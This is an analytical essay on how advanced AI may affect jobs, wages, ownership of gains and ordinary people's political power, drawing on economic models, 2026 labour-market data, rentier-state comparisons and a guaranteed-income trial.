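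Scott Alexander takes the opposite view of a machine with godlike intelligence and benevolence. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, quotes his proposed instruction to it: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." If such a machine could prevent millions of deaths, refusing its rule would have terrible consequences. Humanists can answer that people could take its advice but keep the final decision, as patients do with doctors, and that they can dismiss a bad government but not a permanent ruler. This is a strong argument against handing over power permanently when nobody can be certain that the machine is benevolent. But people could still die preventable deaths if those who keep the final decision ignore good advice.

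Zhou also minds the loss of effort. A friend of his asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never speedrun, and held the world record a couple of days later. A machine's success spoils an activity for someone who wanted to do what no other person or machine could, but it need not end the activity. People still play chess against each other although computers play far better.

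### Workers who want a say

Trade unionists care most about who controls a machine at work, because a well-designed tool does little to protect workers who have no influence over how managers use it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps. One gives cleaners with disabilities step-by-step advice and checks their work by camera. Amazon uses the other, Amazon Flex, to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is much the same, and they admit that employers might profit more from the cleaners' app by using it for surveillance.

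For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 people who were organising technology workers at 28 workplaces in the United States. The interviewees, who included engineers, customer support staff and warehouse workers, described jobs much less secure than the industry's image suggests. Subcontracting separates people who work on the same product, foreign engineers may depend on their employer for a visa, and American unions usually have to win recognition one company at a time. Sum and colleagues think the Californian Ideology makes organising even harder because it leads workers to see success as a personal achievement. Some campaigns have still succeeded, including one in 2019 in which subcontracted Google workers at HCL America formed the first technology union to gain official recognition in the country.

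Sum and colleagues recruited participants partly through an activist network and a conference for organisers, and three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. Although their study is good evidence of what organisers face, it tells us very little about how many programmers agree with the organisers.

Hollywood's screenwriters have gone furthest in setting terms for AI. They had welcomed word processors because they saved time, but in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI, which could imitate the skill that studios paid them for. Under the contract that ended the strike, a writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it. The writers won because studios still needed them. By Brynjolfsson's reasoning, unions will lose this bargaining power as machines improve, so they have good reason to seek protections in contracts and law early.

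### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines will replace workers as suddenly as many founders predict. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate species. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to transform society, at a pace set mainly by how quickly people and organisations can change.

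Acemoglu gives dictation software as an example of the delay in a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu translated as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 per cent accurate in 1997, yet consumers gained almost nothing from the technology for two decades. He expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 per cent of work completely in the next ten years. Programming has moved much faster than dictation did, at least inside the big AI companies.

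In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told an audience of AI researchers that their expectations about AI should affect how they live. People who fear that AI will create a permanent underclass try to get rich before it does. Narayanan expects AI to amplify what people can do, and he advises building skills that complement it. If he is right, those who chased money will have wasted the best time in history to learn. His advice also carries a risk, because those who follow it will have spent years on skills that nobody will pay for if he is wrong.

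In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for institutions to reform and society to become more resilient. Their position gives people no reason to be complacent or to make way for machines. They reject two common attitudes. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics believe that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Other people treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the second points out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster.

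Narayanan says his framework holds unless something breaks the pattern of the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. But Amodei wrote in September that AI was already helping to build its successors, so rapid self-improvement can't be dismissed as a remote possibility.

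The blogger theahura thinks the whole dispute is about whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. In *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026), he describes how this could happen if companies pay people to record themselves working and train the next model on the recordings. This is a plausible account of where AI is heading, but it doesn't show how soon hospitals, courts and building firms would change the way they work.

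### Poverty, a moving line and foreign rivals

Supporters of automation reply that protecting jobs can keep people poor and their work unpleasant. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, distrust the accelerationists' "blind faith in markets", but they too cite studies finding that the jobs easiest to automate tend to be less satisfying. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues have answered this objection for their own programme, because they accept that automation is often useful and the new tasks they want to encourage would raise output as well as pay. Campaigners who would ban a safer or cheaper machine only to save jobs have not answered it, although a dull job is better than no job for someone with no other income.

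A harder objection to answer is that a tool that assists workers today may replace them later. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an assistant for aircraft mechanics, trained on thousands of repairs by experienced technicians, but the same records could help train a machine that works without a mechanic. They argue that most expert work is too important to leave to unreliable systems, and that it would be foolish to plan as though AGI were certain. The first argument weakens as systems become more reliable. For some years after computers beat the world chess champion, a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but eventually the person had nothing to add. Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers more control over the use of their expertise as training data, which might bring them some income after the machine can work without them. The objection still holds for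 workers' bargaining power, which this control would not restore.

President Trump's case against a slowdown suggests a third reply, that a country that holds back will lose to one that does not. Acemoglu is largely unconvinced that rivalry with China will by itself push AI in a socially useful direction. He also wants to redirect AI more than to slow it down, and giving nurses and electricians better tools would not make a country fall behind. He and his colleagues would start with health care and education, which make up about 24 per cent of American output and face little foreign competition, since hospitals, for example, seldom lose patients to foreign ones. Critics have therefore answered the reply for services that people buy close to home, but not for weapons, or for exported goods and software, where a rival that automated fully could undercut producers that kept paying people.

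## Would human work still earn a living wage?

A country could automate faster than its rivals while its own workers earn too little to pay the rent. Andreessen thinks technology will bring people more work at better pay, while the founders of Mechanize expect wages to collapse once machines can do everything. Both could be partly right, because a market can provide work for everyone at wages too low to live on.

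### Comparative advantage and the price of an AI hour

Economists who doubt that machines will make people useless often cite comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because the gain depends on what each gives up to do a task. Suppose an AI system and a person can both write reports and answer customers' calls:

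| | Reports in an hour | Calls in an hour | Reports given up for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Person | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |

The AI system is 100 times as fast as the person at reports but only 20 times as fast at calls. She gives up fewer reports for each call she answers, so she has the comparative advantage in calls. If she spends an hour answering 50 calls, she saves the AI system three minutes, enough to write five reports. She could have written only one in that hour, so dividing the work this way produces four extra reports. An employer therefore has a reason to hire her even though the AI system is better at both jobs.

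Those three minutes also limit her pay. Nobody would pay her more for 50 calls than the price of having the AI system handle them, which is 5% of the price of an AI hour. If an AI hour costs $400, she can earn up to $20 an hour. If it costs $2, she can earn up to 10 cents. She can earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour only if an AI hour costs at least $145. Hanson's uploads face a similar limit, since an employer can always run another copy for little more than the cost of its hardware.

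The price of an AI hour depends on how scarce chips and electricity are and what else companies could do with them. It could stay high for years while demand grows faster than new capacity, but competition would push it down towards the cost of running the machines. The example also illustrates Amodei's objection that people may be more trouble than their work is worth. If the AI system had to spend more than three minutes of every hour instructing the person and checking her work, the employer would gain nothing by hiring her.

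Cheap AI would also lower the prices of the things it makes. An hour on the phone buys five reports at either price. If food and housing became cheaper as fast as AI did, she would live as well on 10 cents an hour as on $20. But rent depends partly on land, which no one can copy. If her wage fell by 99.5 per cent and her rent by only half, she could no longer afford a home. Comparative advantage guarantees people a role in production, as long as they are not too much trouble to employ, but that role may not pay enough to live on.

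### Wages that rise and then collapse

The example shows wages at a single moment. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages might change on the way to full automation. It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding up a column of figures takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal, though people find it easy. In the model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that threshold rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another.

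Each advance in automation pushes wages both up and down. Output grows, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable because production still depends on them. But workers displaced from the automated task crowd into those remaining tasks, which lowers wages. The first effect is stronger early in the process and the second is stronger near the end, so wages rise and then fall.

Wages can fall abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the machines have ten times the capacity of the human workforce. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, when people earn nearly seven times what they would without machines. Wages then fall by about 85 per cent, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. By then there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to do work that a machine could do, for what it would cost to use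 the machine.

Korinek and Suh also simulated four scenarios over time:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 per cent a year and never run out | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Run out in year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | Run out in year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
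| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but the hardest remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The model's settings imply a starting wage of about 1.40 units of output and a wage of 0.5 after full automation, a drop of 64 per cent. The same drop would reduce a $60,000 salary to about $21,000, while output kept growing by 18 per cent a year. Wages recover after the burst because companies eventually build so many machines that the remaining human tasks become scarce again.

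The result depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh think there may be, because the brain has finite computing power. If there is no limit, wages can rise forever, provided the supply of machines grows fast enough to keep up with automation. New occupations do not protect workers in this model, because they combine tasks that people already did before AI existed. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what she wants, writes a request, and reads and judges the answer. A machine that can do each of those tasks can also do her job. Acemoglu and his colleagues, who argue that new tasks can protect workers, would have to show that some of these tasks involve something machines can't learn.

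Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh give resources such as land and minerals a 10 per cent share of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour loses its scarcity value after about 25. Automated research has the opposite effect, because technology could improve fast enough for wages to recover and keep rising. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but did not model them together, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

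People could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that wages could keep growing if there were enough such jobs. A government could also slow automation to protect wages. In their simulation, it would start doing so in year 14, and wages would then grow steadily instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost everything it could have produced.

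### Pay capped by the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computing power will grow without limit and that AI, given enough of it, will be able to do every kind of work, including work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo argues that a patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine, but perhaps not to one that knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour.

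He then classes work as "bottleneck" work if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. The rest is "supplementary" work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performance. Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans.

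Either way, the cost of computing sets a ceiling on pay:

highest possible wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replicate the worker's most demanding task

If an hour of work by a person answering calls saves three minutes of computing, she can't earn more for that hour than the three minutes would cost. The same limit applies to a singer whose job no machine has taken, because if she earned more than it would cost to replicate her, someone would replicate her. Supplementary work stays human because it pays too little to be worth automating.

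Restrepo argues that machines would have to help with every essential task, although Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that AI should leave some of them to people. The supply of human work is fixed while computing keeps growing, so if only people did an essential task, its output would fall further behind and hold back everything else. Once machines helped, the price of the task would depend on their costs. People would still be paid, because using computers for one job means not using them for another. In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare this to the idea that humans might find it worthwhile to trade with ants.

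With pay capped and output growing, the labour share falls to zero. That need not make anyone poor, because total pay can rise while its share of income shrinks. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers who moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way would produce as much as they used to. If their work were worth less than that outside the zone, moving them in would raise the economy's output, and in a competitive market someone would already have done so.

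The argument offers workers limited protection. People in the zone would need farmland, buildings and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that his conclusion can fail if anything other than computing and skill is scarce. He replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents added together would still rise. That would help landlords more than tenants. He also compares totals across all workers, so electricians could gain while accountants lost everything. His baseline is an economy with no computing power at all, so wages could still fall below today's. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages likewise fall to what people would earn without machines, which in their simulations is just over a third of the starting wage.

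By Restrepo's figures, the ceiling may be a long way off for some jobs. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the computers could replicate between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the world's eight billion people. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and an AI system doesn't need as much computing as a whole brain to answer calls, so call-centre workers could reach their ceiling decades before surgeons do.

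How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and affected workers' wages decline slowly. If computing power is plentiful and only know-how is missing, a worker's pay can drop as soon as an AI system masters the last task that only people could do.

### Tasks that machines never master

Workers would fare best if machines never mastered some essential task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". A builder with free bricks and instant architectural drawings will still put up few houses if there are few electricians.

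To show how much weak links matter, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at part of the economy's work and nothing else changes:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated work's share of GDP, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. For cognitive labour, the paper's rough estimate of s is about a third. With σ at 0.3, the paper's preferred value, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple, so the modest result depends heavily on tasks being poor substitutes for each other.

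In the long run, labour's share of income depends on whether machines can do every task. If they can, it falls to zero. But if 5 per cent of tasks always need a human, such as running a kindergarten or calming a patient with dementia through the night, the share would rise towards 100 per cent. Machines would make everything else in almost unlimited quantities, so its price would fall towards nothing and people would spend nearly all their money on what only humans could do. Andreessen's example of a family facing a $100 television and a million-dollar degree describes a similar economy, although there regulation keeps the machines out.

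In one set of simulations, Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pace of automation. Growth reaches only about 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and for the first 75 years the simulated path looks the same whether or not everything is eventually automated. In another, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. These numbers are rough, and Jones and Tonetti mark them as preliminary. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call "heroic".

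A high labour share also helps only people who can do the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti treat all labour as interchangeable, but a 55-year-old accountant may not be able to work as an electrician. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of star workers can earn more and more while most people's wages collapse.

Andreessen's forecast therefore holds only if machines remain unable to do some essential tasks and enough people can do them. If Mechanize succeeds in automating everything, the models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo support its founders' view that pay will no longer rise in step with output. The models don't establish that wages would fall below subsistence. That would depend on whether land, energy and housing stayed expensive while machine labour became cheap, and on how much automated research raised the value of everyone's work.

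### Jobs and pay in late 2026

None of this had happened in the United States by late 2026, when unemployment was low but employers were hardly adding jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent, from 4.4 per cent in December 2025, but the rate counts only people who are looking for work, and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly pay had risen by 3 per cent over the year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so the average worker could buy slightly less. *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (CBS News, 2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, so AI is not the obvious cause.

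Young people in jobs exposed to AI have done worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

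Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This fits Brynjolfsson's earlier argument for building machines that assist workers.

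Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for differences in education, some of it began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. But it remains when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI probably caused part of the gap, but how much is uncertain.

Layoff counts are the least reliable evidence. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left, and it may include cuts that managers would have made anyway but preferred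 to blame on technology. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, which is hard to explain by changes in what AI can do.

Goldman's economists also estimate that construction jobs connected with data centres are 319,000 above trend. Lichtenberg warns against subtracting one figure from the other, because they measure different things and the construction jobs end once the data centres are built. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana. People who lose jobs to AI seem to struggle afterwards. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports Goldman's findings that workers aged 35 and over suffer most and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human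 Jobs* (2026) reports that in August the bank still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October it saw them spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

### What the figures can show about full automation

These figures are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by the end of 2026. They are also useful for checking forecasts that give dates. In 2025, Amodei warned of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment within one to five years. Unemployment had not reached that range by November 2026, but the five-year period does not end until 2030.

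Current labour-market data are poor evidence about what would happen under full automation. According to the official survey that Goldman cites, only a quarter of American workplaces were using AI. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages keep rising until machines can do more than four fifths of all tasks, so pay data alone would show no problem until shortly before wages collapsed. Both Andreessen and Mechanize's founders would expect a healthy labour market at this stage. The gap for young workers is also inconclusive, because it could be the start of general displacement or a painful adjustment like those that earlier technologies caused.

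Pay in the most exposed occupations would be more informative. If Andreessen is right, people who lose tasks to AI should move to other work at similar or better wages. If Restrepo's ceiling is starting to limit wages, the pay of call-centre staff or programmers should begin to fall with the price of the computing that can replace them. As of June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found a change in hiring but not in base pay. Employers may prefer leaving posts empty to cutting salaries, in which case the ceiling would first show up in young people's failure to find a first job, and only later in wage statistics.

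## Would people without wages keep income, power and purpose?

Falling pay would matter less to people who had another income, and Barnett and colleagues expect investments and government payments to provide one. Even if they are right, people who live on payments could lose their influence over whoever pays them, or miss working.

### Who would own the gains

The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that 58 per cent of American families own shares, including those held through funds and retirement accounts (Beren 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). But the typical shareholding family in the lower half by income had only $12,600 in shares. If that grew tenfold, as Barnett and colleagues expect output to do, a 4 per cent return would pay about $5,000 a year. The 42 per cent of families without shares would get no such income.

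The totals are even more lopsided. In early 2026 the poorer half of households owned 1.1 per cent of equities and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The next 40 per cent owned 11.6 per cent, by the Federal Reserve's count, which leaves about 87 per cent for the richest tenth. Suppose a boom in automation added an average of $10,000 per household to the value of these holdings, and everyone gained in proportion to what they already had:

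| US households, by wealth | Share of equities and mutual funds | Average gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 50 per cent | 1.1 per cent | $220 |
| Next 40 per cent | 11.6 per cent | $2,900 |
| Richest 10 per cent | 87.3 per cent | $87,300 |

These figures exclude homes and workplace pension funds, which families own more equally than other funds and shares. A home saves its owner rent, but she can't spend its value without selling it or borrowing against it. The trend also counts against Barnett and colleagues, since the middle group owned 21.2 per cent of equities and funds in 2002, nearly twice its present share. Bloomberg's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in wealth inequality mainly to three years of stock market gains. Most investors would receive the profits of automation through such gains.

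Government payments are a better prospect. The growth in social spending that Barnett and colleagues cite has gone to people "for whom employment is most burdensome and least useful", such as the old and the disabled. Full automation would put everyone in that position. But most of the money pays for pensions and health care. Across the OECD, cash support for working-age people is only about 4 per cent of output, and it doesn't always grow as a country gets richer. In 1996, about 68 of every 100 poor American families with children received cash welfare. Congress then imposed work requirements and time limits, and by 2020 the number had fallen to 21.

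Politicians who supported those rules wanted parents to take jobs, and might drop the rules once there were no jobs to take. Some redistribution therefore seems likely in rich democracies. The history is a poor guide to how generous it would be, because it all comes from a time when governments raised most of their money from workers.

Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance to rich democracies, but most people live elsewhere. The poorest half of humanity owns about 2 per cent of the world's wealth (Madhyamam, *World Inequality Report 2026 finds 0.001% own three times wealth of half*), or about €6,500 each (calculated from Bloomberg, *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds*, 2025). A 4 per cent return on that would be €260 a year, less than the average monthly income in sub-Saharan Africa, €300 (People's Archive of Rural India, *World Inequality Report 2026*),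 so investments could not replace wages there.

Brookings finds that the poorest half of the world's people raised their share of consumption from 7 per cent in 2000 to 12 per cent in 2025. Much of that gain came from wages, such as those paid in China's export factories, and machines that undercut cheap labour would remove this way out of poverty. Foreign aid would make up little of the lost income. Rich countries gave about $210 billion in 2024. If aid and output both rose tenfold, and all the aid went to the poorer half of the world, each person would get about $500 a year. That would transform the lives of the very poorest, but it would replace few people's wages, and the recipients could not vote in the countries that paid.

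Barnett and colleagues' forecast would be much more convincing if a large public fund already owned a substantial part of the AI industry, or if workers' share of a country's income fell sharply and its government raised working-age benefits enough to make up the loss. For the forecast to be convincing for people in poor countries, there would need to be a binding agreement to share the gains across borders, and no government has signed one.

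### Why governments and companies look after people

People visibly control the institutions around them by voting and choosing what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these institutions' need for people to keep them running may be a more important, though less visible, source of control. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. The paper suggests that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

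AI could weaken all of these pressures. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies would depend less on having a skilled and productive population, and one with automated police would have less to fear from protests. Elections might continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring the results or by cutting back civil liberties.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without any AI system plotting to take over. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human approval. It can then spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits, and a government afraid of falling behind other countries has a reason to agree. People might remain rich while directing a shrinking part of the economy. In a worse version, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

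This argument is a problem for Mechanize and for Altman's plans to share the wealth, because redistribution replaces wages by making people depend on the state. Taxpayers have some power over a government that needs their money, but a government that instead hands out wealth produced by machines gains power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's security would then depend entirely on the government continuing to serve them.

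Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Technology companies gave programmers free meals and laundry because rivals wanted to hire them. Drago and Laine use the same idea to answer those who expect some jobs to survive because customers prefer humans. Parents may always want a human teacher, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Like people who talk about a "permanent underclass", they fear that social mobility would end.

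Retired people are an obvious counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments spend more on them than on almost anyone else, largely because they vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Drago and Laine can accept this, since they count votes as a source of power, but they have to show that votes would lose their influence once voters had no economic importance. The example of pensioners can't settle that, because the governments that pay them still need other people to work.

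The gradual scenarios are also weak on timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that they all assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. But workers who were losing their jobs could still vote to interrupt it, and electricians and dockers could strike for as long as data centres needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence public opinion, and governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. They may be right, but if office jobs disappear long before the jobs of soldiers and police officers, people will have some years to secure legal rights to an income while they can still make demands.

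### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

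The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to what the rulers feared. A ruler who faces a credible threat of revolt wins loyalty by providing schools and hospitals, and Oman's sultan had fought a rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s. This is a discouraging precedent for an automated state, because surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

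Norway is the best case. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite research showing that countries with fairly strong democracies generally stayed democratic after such discoveries, while most others became less democratic. That is good news for rich democracies, but Norway's government still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources, and most adults there have jobs. The fund could not replace their wages either. Spending 3 per cent of it a year, about what the government's own rule allows, would give each person roughly $9,000.

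Barnett and colleagues compare future humanity to Qatar's citizens and mention the country's migrants only as a workforce. A migrant on the minimum wage earns 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus food and lodging. The minimum pension for a citizen is about twenty times that wage. Migrants cannot vote or join a trade union, and their right to stay usually depends on having an employer.

Qatar also counts against the simplest version of Drago and Laine's argument. The country could not function without its migrants, but each of them has little power because employers can recruit a replacement abroad. Citizens are much less necessary as workers and live far better. Being needed therefore doesn't guarantee good treatment, and some people are treated well without being needed, at least while there are few of them and their rulers want their loyalty. Even so, Qatari citizens don't have much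 power. Qatar held its first advisory council elections in 2021, for two thirds of the seats, and abolished the elections in 2024.

A state that pays people for being citizens also has a reason to limit citizenship. In Fair Observer's *From Minneapolis to Kuwait*, the commentator Barnard argues that a promise of lifelong security creates pressure to decide who is fully a citizen. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. If every American adult received $150,000 a year, as Barnett and colleagues suggest, voters would have a strong financial motive to refuse new citizens.

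Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. If that share rose towards the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, their theory predicts that governments would start to spend less on ordinary people. If a democracy drew most of its revenue from AI companies for a decade or two, and still funded its schools and voted out its leaders, that would be good evidence that they are wrong.

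### The OpenResearch cash trial

Sam Altman helped fund the most detailed American study of what people do with a guaranteed income. He contributed $14 million, according to The Decoder, and OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory he founded, organized the study. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* traces the project to his belief that people may need a basic income as AI takes their jobs.

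The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, all from households with low or modest incomes. Researchers chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month and served as a comparison. The main results come from Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, which they revised in January 2026, and from Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*:

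| Outcome | Recipients of $1,000 compared with recipients of $50 |
|---|---|
| Hours worked | 1.3 fewer a week, from an average of about 30 |
| Employment | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Personal income, excluding the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Spending | About $300 a month higher |
| Stress and access to food | Much better at first, but the gains soon faded |
| Physical health | No improvement |
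| Mental health | No improvement after the first year |

Recipients' partners cut their working hours by about as much as the recipients did. Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for work. Recipients became more interested in starting businesses, but hardly any more of them started one. Those who worked did not have better jobs. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that over half of the extra spending researchers could measure went on food, transport and housing, and that recipients spent $22 a month more on helping other people, a rise of 26 per cent.

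The payments made people happier in the first year, but by the second the gain was small and statistically insignificant. Vivalt and colleagues connect this with the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people to get used to better circumstances. A one-year trial would have missed this decline. Recipients still benefited from the money, because they could buy more and chose to spend some of it on working less. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that people value time away from work highly, "at least given the kind of work available" to them.

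The trial is good evidence against the fear that a modest guaranteed income makes most people stop working, but much weaker evidence about a world without jobs. The payments added about 40 per cent to an average household income of $29,900, so most recipients still needed wages, and they knew the money would end after three years. Their friends and neighbours were still working. They also chose to work less and could look for a job again, whereas people replaced by machines would not have that choice. A permanent payment large enough to live on could have very different effects on work and happiness.

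### Losing a job and losing work

Unemployed people are usually less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but unemployment takes away several things at once, including income, status, company and something to do. Retirement helps to separate the effects of these losses, because an unemployed person who retires still has no job, but other people stop expecting them to have one.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed people in a long-running German survey as they retired. Unemployed people became substantially more satisfied when they retired. The gain was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice the gain newlyweds report, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). People who retired from a job showed no such rise.

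Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb use social norms to explain why unemployed people become more satisfied when they retire. Society expects healthy adults of working age to have jobs, so unemployed people feel that they are failing until they retire and the expectation no longer applies. In an article for VoxEU, they conclude that this loss of identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment, because retirement returned satisfaction to its level before the last spell without work. They also found a larger gain among people who retired because of outside circumstances, which makes it less likely that people simply retired when they were already becoming happier.

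If they are right, full automation might hurt less than unemployment does now, since nobody would expect anyone to have a job. This supports Hans Moravec's hope that people would take easily to lifelong retirement. But the retired Germans were old enough to have had careers, unlike a 20-year-old whom nobody had ever needed, and part of their relief may have come from no longer having to look for work.

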